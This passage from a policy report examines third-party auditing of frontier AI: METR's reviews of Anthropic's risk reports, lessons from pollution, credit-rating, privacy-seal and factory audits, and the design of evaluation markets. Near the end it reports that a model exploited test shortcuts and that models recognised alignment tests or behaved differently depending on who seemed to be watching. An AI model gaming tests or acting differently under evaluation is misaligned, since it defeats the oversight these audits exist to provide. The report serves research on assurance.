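That last proposal would do the most to fix the weakness in the Belfer data. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires something similar of large platforms. If frontier developers promised such replies, failing to respond would break their commitments, whereas now a missing response could have almost any explanation.

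### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argues in published reports that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and it has let METR review several of these reports. Two reviews from earlier in 2026 are examples of outside influence on a document. In March, METR (2026) reviewed both the original February version of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and a revised version that Anthropic had sent it. METR expected the public text to be updated to match the revision. In May, METR published an original and an updated review of part of another Anthropic report, and again expected changes to the public version.

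Revising a risk report may matter if the company uses the report to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy, because an error in the argument could lead to an error in the decision. But correcting the report doesn't change what the model does, so counting these corrections as fixes to a system would overstate METR's effect.

The August 2026 risk report led to two further reviews. The October one covered misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"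 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's agreement is more worrying than it sounds, because its reason for reassurance becomes weaker as the models become more capable, unless the safeguards improve too. Similarly, an inspector could agree that a bank is unlikely to lose much from a safe containing only $50 while thinking the lock is poor, but would change that verdict as soon as the bank put more money inside.

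The reviewers described the October review as relatively lightweight. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and started before the new access arrangements. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made only minor changes after its comments and did not change their conclusions. That is a good sign about this review, but it doesn't show how Anthropic would have used its veto if the reviewers had judged the risk to be high.

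In November, METR examined the risk that AI systems that speed up AI research could make capabilities grow faster than a company can test or control them. It had far more access, including a private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. But it judged that the August report had understated the acceleration, and that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

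METR published its evidence the same day, 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If a year's progress now takes six months, a three-month safety evaluation of a new model takes up half of that period instead of a quarter.

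Readers can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said that publishing it could help other developers accelerate, which is a plausible safety reason and also a commercial one. The terms of the review allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. With that disclosure, readers know how much they are taking on trust, which is more than they learn from most system cards, but they still have to trust METR's reading of the hidden data.

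On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

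The dates don't establish that METR forced Anthropic's admission. Anthropic had seen METR's work before publication because it had to decide on redactions, so the five-day gap doesn't measure how long it took to respond. Its models were also improving throughout the autumn, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose important facts regardless of an evaluator's views. Anthropic's stated grounds also differ from METR's. METR was unsure whether the company had already crossed the threshold in July, and Anthropic's statement about future models doesn't concede that it had.

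METR may still have influenced Anthropic, perhaps by making it harder to keep defending the August assessment. Outsiders could judge this better if Anthropic published a point-by-point reply listing which of METR's conclusions it accepted, when it accepted them, and what it changed in its safeguards or its use of the models as a result.

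## Evidence from older audit markets on who pays the auditor

Many outside reviewers of AI systems are paid by the companies they review. New York employers hire their own bias auditors, HireVue commissioned ORCAA, and Meta pays Guidehouse. The market is too young to show how much this affects the reports, but pollution auditors, credit-rating agencies, website certifiers and factory auditors have had similar arrangements for years. Researchers have compared their reports with independent measurements or with reports by assessors paid by someone else.

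### Why a flattering report can pay

When the client pays, an auditor who writes a harsh report can lose next year's contract, while one who writes a flattering report risks little because few people repeat an audit.

Suppose an auditor can keep $150,000 in future fees by writing a false, flattering report instead of an honest one. There is a 10% chance that the false report will be detected and cost the auditor $1 million in fines, lawsuits and lost business. The expected loss is $100,000, so the false report is more profitable. If a regulator starts rechecking a random sample of audits and the chance of detection rises to 20%, the expected loss rises to $200,000. The honest report is more profitable whenever the chance of detection is above 15%.

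| Arrangement | Gain from flattery | Chance of detection | Expected loss | Net value of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the auditor, few rechecks | $150,000 | 10% | $100,000 | +$50,000 |
| Client chooses the auditor, random rechecks | $150,000 | 20% | $200,000 | −$50,000 |
| Someone else chooses the auditor, few rechecks | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | −$100,000 |

In the last row, flattery gains the auditor nothing because the client has no say in who gets the next contract. That assumes the client doesn't offer a bribe, which is one reason to combine outside assignment with rechecks. If the penalty for a false report were only $500,000, flattery would still pay in the second row.

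Many auditors are honest even when it costs them money. But if nine of the ten auditors in a city are strict, the companies with the most to hide have good reason to seek out the one who is lenient.

### The pollution trial in Gujarat

In 2009 the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat worked with researchers to test a different way of hiring and paying auditors. Under a scheme the state's High Court introduced in 1996, highly polluting plants already had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. On paper, auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around $800, so some auditors were presumably not taking all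 the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants between the existing system and a new one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool.
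- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got about $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The rechecks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Many auditors seem to have invented readings that were low enough to comply with the law but not low enough to look suspicious.

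Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more violations at plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from recruiting better auditors. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors under the new system still put 39% of smoke readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

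This trial is especially relevant to AI assurance because the researchers also measured the behaviour of the audited plants. About six months after the last audits, they surveyed emissions at plants in both groups, including plants that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread. For one common water pollutant it was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste got no further treatment, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams. The legal limit was 30.)

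Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also be chance. This pattern fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave plants just over the limit little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

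The average also depends heavily on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell by nearly half, to 0.11 standard deviations, and was barely statistically significant. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

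We can't tell from the trial which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Two comparisons offer some clues, though neither was randomised. Auditors' reported pollution levels jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, and auditors at plants under the old system became more accurate after a recheck. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have had much effect, because unmonitored auditors could have kept the money or passed it back to their clients. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300. They also warn that the results might have weakened after two years if the people doing the rechecks had started colluding with auditors.

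Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that gives auditors and officials no choice, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network to which the trial's authors belong. India's national rules for environmental audits, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), also require random assignment. But other clauses still refer to audits that the company assigns, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines, so it is unclear how much of the tested package will apply nationally.

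### When credit-rating agencies changed who paid

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and a better rating lets the borrower pay less interest. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issue bonds, while S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. That gap allowed a natural experiment, a comparison in which events rather than researchers change the conditions for only one group.

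Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise, about a fifth of a rating category, reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

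Because Moody's rated the same bonds, a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the change. But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. A company that pays an agency may also share confidential information with it. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to investor-paid ones. On this view, S&P's old ratings were too low because it had too little information.

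Both explanations could be partly right. Better information may have improved ratings overall, while fees made the agency more lenient toward its highest-paying clients. The same trade-off exists in AI evaluation, where a developer may share information with its chosen assessor that it would never share with an outsider.

Charging investors for credit ratings doesn't guarantee neutrality either. An investor who already owns a bond wants it to be rated highly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny from a rated company's more sophisticated investors reduces the bias. Insurers or customers who paid for AI audits might also prefer certain findings. An insurer, for example, might want a harsh report to justify a higher premium.

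### Privacy seals and adverse selection

The companies that seek certification may also differ from those that don't. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied the seals that websites display to reassure visitors. He compared the member lists of two certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with safety ratings that a company called SiteAdvisor gave to about half a million popular sites. To rate a site, SiteAdvisor's software signed up for its emails, installed its downloads and recorded any spam or spyware.

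| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, which occurs when the people most eager to accept an offer are those the person making it least wants, and that person can't tell them apart from the rest. For example, people who expect to fall ill are more eager to buy health insurance. Similarly, a dubious website has more to gain from a seal than a shop that everyone already trusts, and can get one just as easily if the certifier checks very little.

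A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. But about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites.

TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year, so rejecting applicants or expelling members would have cost it money. It had reportedly revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without concluding that any required a member to change anything.

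Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's tests also covered different things from TRUSTe's rules, which were mainly about privacy policies, so a site could follow those rules and still send hundreds of emails a week. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. If so, certification changed behaviour, although for some sites the change may only have been a reworded privacy policy. Edelman's comparison can't rule out such changes, because a dubious site could improve before certification and still be worse than average.

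BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, so charging clients can't by itself explain TRUSTe's results. BBBOnLine had stricter checks, requiring applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The sample included only three untrustworthy sites, so BBBOnLine's apparent advantage over uncertified sites could be chance. It was also slow to approve applicants, had issued only 631 certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants. A strict AI seal could also certify few vendors if they can buy a lenient one elsewhere.

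### What makes factory auditors record more violations

Big clothing and electronics brands often pay auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, though sometimes the factory pays. Short, Toffel and Hugill's *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. It compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results.

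Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They recorded 8% fewer when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited that factory before. They recorded about one more violation for every seven additional training courses that the best-trained member of the team had taken. All-male teams recorded fewer violations than mixed or all-female teams, though the reason is unclear from the data.

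The payment effect is much smaller than the effect of the Gujarat reforms, which also included random assignment, rechecks and accuracy bonuses. The two effects aren't directly comparable, because nobody rechecked the factories in the payment study. A team that records more violations is probably more thorough, but it might just be fussier. The payer also wasn't assigned at random, so a factory that pays for its own audit might have improved beforehand.

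Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* summarises similar findings from a review by Short and Toffel of studies of financial auditors, government programmes and supply chains. Assessors tended to be more lenient when they were paid directly by the company they were checking, had known it for a long time, could sell it other services, faced more competition, or had less training. Changing who pays would therefore address only one of several causes of leniency.

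Some evidence suggests that monitoring improves factories, even under these conditions. Auditors recorded about 0.9 fewer violations at a supplier's second audit than at its first, and 2.8 fewer at its fourth. Factories may have been fixing the problems auditors found or learning what to hide. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) identifies circumstances in which codes of conduct and monitoring are more likely to be accompanied by better working conditions. That is a correlation, but it makes private audits hard to dismiss as mere show.

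Researchers may also tend to study markets that already have a bad reputation. In Gujarat the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed before the trial that the audits were unreliable. A market that worked well would have left much less room for improvement.

### What carries over to AI

Random rechecks should work well for AI systems whenever a second evaluator can repeat the test. For example, two auditors who calculate impact ratios from the same hiring records should get the same answer. Rechecks would also expose an auditor who had used only the favorable rows of a dataset. When the state reviewed New York City's bias audits, it found far more potential violations than the city had, so rechecks might find many problems too.

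Many risks from general-purpose models are harder to recheck than smoke emissions. Smoke has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a large gap between two readings taken days apart is suspicious. If two teams test whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack, one might get dangerous help in 1% of attempts and the other in 6%. The first team might be dishonest, but it might also have had less time or less skilful testers. If the first team's fee depended on matching the second team's result, both would have a reason to use the same predictable tests. A regulator could instead rerun the first team's exact prompts on the same version of the model, which would catch invented results but not weak prompts.

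Gujarat's plants knew the audit dates in advance and could have run their filters harder on those days. An AI company could similarly give its evaluator a more cautious version of its model than the one it sells. Unannounced tests of the public product would catch this, and they are easy to run when anyone can buy access. Such tests are much harder for a model that a company uses only internally.

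Random assignment depends on having enough companies and auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year. Thousands of employers use hiring software, so a city could run a similar scheme for bias audits, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If five developers were randomly matched with five evaluators each year, an evaluator would have a 67% chance of getting the same developer again within five years. The developer could no longer drop a harsh evaluator, but the same people would keep meeting, and in the factory audits familiarity was associated with fewer recorded violations. That could happen even if the evaluator, like METR, takes no fee from the developer.

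Frequent rotation would also waste expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's books. A developer's internal systems are probably at least as hard to learn. They also expect auditors in a concentrated market to care more about their reputations, but they doubt, given recent US financial history, that this is enough without regulatory oversight.

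The largest difference may be in the consequences of an honest report. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and the plants that cleaned up were those most likely to face these penalties. New York's audit law has no such penalty for a poor result, and findings about frontier models have rarely led to binding action by policymakers. Paying auditors differently could make reports on AI systems more accurate, but companies would still need a reason to act on them.

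## A commercial market in frontier-model safety evaluation

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies will be buying in a young market with few qualified sellers and no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier model.

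### Sellers, buyers and products

The sellers come from several fields. METR and Transluce are non-profit research groups. AIUC is a start-up that combines standards, audits and insurance for AI agents. Schellman, an established cybersecurity assessor, now also assesses AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, also evaluates AI systems for clients. Government institutes such as UK AISI run similar tests but don't sell them.

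The developer of an unreleased model is usually the one who buys tests of it, since nobody else can grant access to it. A bank or hospital that uses the finished model may buy a check of its own application, and an insurer may want one before covering the application's mistakes.

Governments also need evaluation results, but they don't always pay for them. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, lists a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force that tests models for manipulation on behalf of the EU's AI Office. The charity also links manipulation tests to a drop of more than 50 percentage points in how often Google's Gemini complied with requests on the topics tested. That would be a large change in behaviour, but the figure comes from a fundraising page.

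The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides the services that developers use into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Suppose a developer's tests put a new model just below the company's threshold for dangerous biological skills. An outside firm could confirm the result by repeating the tests, or by examining whether they measure the right thing, since a test of microbiology knowledge may not measure the ability to make a weapon. It could check the result's robustness with its own methods, such as trying to break the safeguards. Or it could supplement the developer's team with a specialist the company lacks.

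These services don't all deserve the same trust. A firm that only repeats the developer's tests will probably miss whatever those tests miss, and a specialist on loan to the developer adds to its work without checking it. Yet the developer could describe any of these services in a system card as a third-party assessment.

### Who pays evaluators now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card, and the same evaluators appear in different developers' cards. Some of these evaluators receive money from developers whose models they help to assess.

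The count treats a quick set of automated questions and a month of expert attacks as one evaluation each, so 32% doesn't measure the outsiders' share of the effort. It also reflects only what evaluators and funders disclose, so financial ties may be more common than it shows. Evidence that a developer funds an evaluator doesn't establish that the money changed any result.

According to Curi, METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation that cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and the recusal of evaluators with conflicts of interest (*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026)). A rule against result-dependent pay prevents crude bribes, but a developer can still decide whether to renew an evaluator's contract based on its results.

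Refusing developers' money doesn't remove every financial pressure. The study of system cards found that funding for evaluations comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than would be expected by chance. An evaluator with two large donors may worry about their opinions much as a commercial firm worries about its biggest client. A developer can also withhold access regardless of who funds the evaluation.

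Personal ties are harder to avoid because the field is small. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. These would reduce conflicts of interest but also shrink the supply of evaluators who know how the companies' systems work.

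### Where demand comes from

Developers' safety policies create little firm demand for outside evaluation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 25% for having outsiders replicate its evaluations. In the framework, OpenAI promised independent evaluation only if it judged that a deployment warranted deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

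The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that could pose systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. They may skip the independent tests if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. A shortage of evaluators can therefore excuse developers from independent testing as well as delay it. The code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't make clear what that means.

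Illinois will be the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Compulsory yearly audits give auditors predictable income, so they can afford to train staff before the first contracts arrive.

In September 2026 California's governor signed one law setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The governor also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators and define an adequate audit.

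The most immediate source of demand is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the six companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board that makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding. The White House published the first deadlines in early December:

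| What each company should have | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A published schedule for its technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic company standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent directors (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

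A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The board committee could meet a month later, before the auditor has tested anything.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Anthropic might count its existing arrangement with METR, while another company might hire an accounting firm to check that its safety team exists and keeps minutes. Both could claim to have kept the same promise, so the criticism is fair, even though Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from rules that favour firms like it.

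### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

Businesses that buy AI agents have their own reasons to want proof that the agents are safe. AIUC-1 is a certificate for such agents. According to Desai, AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, recently announced a joint service that pairs the certificate with SOC 2. SOC 2 is an established examination in which an accounting firm reports on how a company protects its customers' data, including who can log in and what happens after a breach. Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report before they buy software.

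SOC 2 deals with controls such as server security, while AIUC-1 adds quarterly technical tests of the agent. Both matter because an agent running on well-protected servers can still follow a malicious instruction hidden in an email. If a fault appears at a random time and the next test always catches it, the fault goes undetected for about six weeks on average with quarterly tests, compared with six months with yearly ones.

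Regular retests strengthen the last step from tool to outcome, which is whether a fix keeps working on the live system. The certificate may also encourage repairs, because a vendor that fails could lose sales. How often this happens is unknown without figures on how many agents fail and what their makers then change. The vendor also typically chooses and pays its assessor, as in most of the older audit markets. And a product certificate is little evidence about models that a developer uses only internally. METR found weaknesses in the monitoring of internal use at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

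### Four ways to organise the market

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier audit to carry one of four AI Assurance Levels. The level describes how confident readers can be in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. A thorough audit could therefore receive a high level even if it finds that the company's safeguards are terrible.

At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes decisions, rather than mostly assessing a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They propose Level 2, which gives auditors more access to private information, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't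 yet feasible, and they propose research and pilots to make them so.

This design mainly strengthens the audit's findings. An auditor with better access will miss less, and a reader can tell a Level 1 audit from a Level 2 audit without studying the methods. The design also makes the company slightly more likely to act, since its board and executives would receive the full report, but no level requires them to fix anything. Several of the proposal's many authors work for evaluators that would probably get more work from it, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

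Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" to keep AI auditors honest, modelled on the PCAOB, the US body that inspects the auditors of public companies. The new body could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation, and its inspections would resemble the rechecks in the Gujarat trial.

Licensed verification organisations are private assessors that need official approval. Under this design, a government sets requirements for both developers and assessors, a developer picks an approved assessor, and the assessor certifies the model if it meets the requirements. State senator Jerry McNerney wrote California's new law on standards for such organisations. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal draft bill from June 2026, has a subtitle on independent verification.

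Licensing assessors gives developers more reason to take the first two steps, hiring an assessor and using one, if they need a certificate to sell their models. Assessors also risk more by writing a flattering report, because they could lose their licence. However, developers still choose among the approved firms, so the most lenient one may get the most business. And if a certificate protected developers from lawsuits but failure brought no penalty, they would have a strong reason to buy certificates but little reason to make their models safer. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a scheme could protect companies more than people, and this is one way that could happen.

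Pooling fees would mean that companies no longer pay their evaluators directly. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and cites the collapse of Enron, the US energy company, as an example of how financial dependence weakens oversight. A fund can also assign evaluators to companies, as happened with pollution auditors in the Gujarat trial, and this should make the evaluators' findings more honest.

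The fund's managers would need protection too. If the companies that pay into it also choose its board, they could favour lenient evaluators together more easily than any of them could alone. A voluntary fund would also lose money whenever a company left in anger over a report. More honest reporting may not lead a company to fix the problem unless someone can penalise it, as Gujarat's regulator could.

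Government evaluators can work without taking fees from developers. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* compares evaluations built by governments, by contractors working with them, by grant-funded organisations and by AI companies, and gives nine criteria for choosing between them. Some current US proposals go further by requiring a government body to approve systems before release. Such a body could strengthen nearly every step, because it could demand a test, use classified knowledge of weapons to interpret the results, and refuse permission until the developer fixed any problems it found.

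UK AISI and CAISI have much less power because they rely on developers' cooperation. A government evaluator may also struggle to match AI companies' salaries or to finish before a launch. It is independent of companies but not of politicians, and Curi reports that the current White House prefers the industry to police itself. An administration that disliked a finding could cut the evaluator's budget or keep the finding secret.

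These designs can be combined. For example, a licensed firm could carry out a Level 2 audit paid for from a common fund, and a government institute could recheck a sample of the firm's work. Every combination still needs someone with the power and the will to act on a bad result.

### What a market does well

Commercial firms could expand faster than charities or governments because their fees grow with demand. Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic funding as unpredictable and too small to support a large field. METR has six people working inside Anthropic. If all six signatories wanted a team of that size, evaluators would have to find 36 people with rare skills.

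Another advantage is that firms can specialise. One can concentrate on biological risks and another on stolen passwords, and both can reuse their tools for many clients. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies and argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. A single government office would struggle to assemble that expertise, but several firms could do it together. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone have enough expertise and agility.

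Customers can also put pressure on developers in a way that voluntary promises do not. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in government purchasing and clearer rules on insurance for AI risks. A developer that ignores a critical report may take it more seriously if a ministry refuses to buy the model or an insurer raises the premium. Government buyers and insurers can therefore affect whether a company acts on a finding, which better evaluation methods mostly do not change.

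A commercial market in safety evaluation works best when the customer would suffer the harm. A hospital has good reason to pay for a test of whether an agent leaks its patients' records. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon, because it would bear only a tiny part of the damage. Ordinary demand will therefore probably produce too little testing for the catastrophic risks that make frontier models a special concern. Governments would have to require or pay for that testing, though private firms could still do the work.

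### Lenient evaluators and cheap tests

A developer with several evaluators to choose from can improve its chances of a good report even if every evaluator is honest. If an unsafe model has an 80% chance of failing any one evaluator's test, a developer that hires one evaluator and publishes the result has a 20% chance of making the model look safe. If it privately hires three and publishes only the best result, the chance rises to 49%, assuming the three results are independent. The standard terms that Brundage and colleagues propose to stop companies from shopping for auditors would help, especially if developers also had to announce each evaluation before it began.

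A narrow contract can have the same effect as a lenient evaluator. In an example from Desai, a firm agrees to examine only some of a developer's controls and writes a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. New York City's hiring audits have a similar weakness because they cover impact ratios but not most other faults.

The tests are immature, which makes leniency hard to detect. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives several examples.

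A safety test with a small budget can understate what a model can do. In a UK AISI test of hacking skills, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A developer that wants a reassuring result could therefore pay for a small test. Evaluators that compete on price would have a commercial reason to offer one, and a regulator that looked only for fraud would find nothing wrong.

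Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of the tests, and excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about six hours.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by telling it, in effect, that high scores might lead to restrictions. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of cases its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, versus none in a comparison condition. This makes the good behaviour harder to interpret. Krywko describes a related experiment in which Transluce changed only the identity of the user. Frontier models were slightly more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI companies,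 and newer models no longer revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person.

OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its products, and it asks evaluators to include a baseline run with its own coding tool, Codex. Its advice is still sensible. OpenAI wants evaluators to report what claim the test supports, how large the budget was and how they looked for cheating. A buyer who gets those details can at least recognise a cursory test. But disclosure doesn't settle how much testing is enough, and without a standard the developer and its evaluator will decide that themselves.

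### Whether evaluation legitimises development

Some critics object to evaluation regimes altogether. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations assume companies may keep developing AI until somebody proves a particular system dangerous. The essay would put the burden of proof on the companies, especially since experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction and many expect the danger to arise during development, before there is a product to test. It also notes that UK AISI says its evaluations aren't comprehensive assessments of a system's safety.

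The objection has some force. An evaluation that finds nothing wrong can easily become an argument for release, even if the evaluator ran out of time. Alarming results can also help the developer, since a model that can hack a bank impresses investors. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used somewhat frightening capability results to their own advantage, and that this exposes evaluators to suspicion of collaboration.

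Evaluation can also be part of a system that puts the burden of proof on developers instead of the public. A government could prohibit release until a developer had shown that its model was safe, and it would need evaluators to judge the evidence. A slowdown in AI development would also need evaluators. Krywko reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of their models and proposed embedded evaluators to verify that they did.

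The dispute is therefore partly about whether a rule determines what happens after a bad test result. Without one, the developer decides, which is the situation the critics describe. Removing the evaluators wouldn't give that decision to anyone else. Development would probably continue with less public information, unless the loss of reassurance led governments to intervene. There is little evidence on how likely such intervention is.

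### What employees may tell an evaluator

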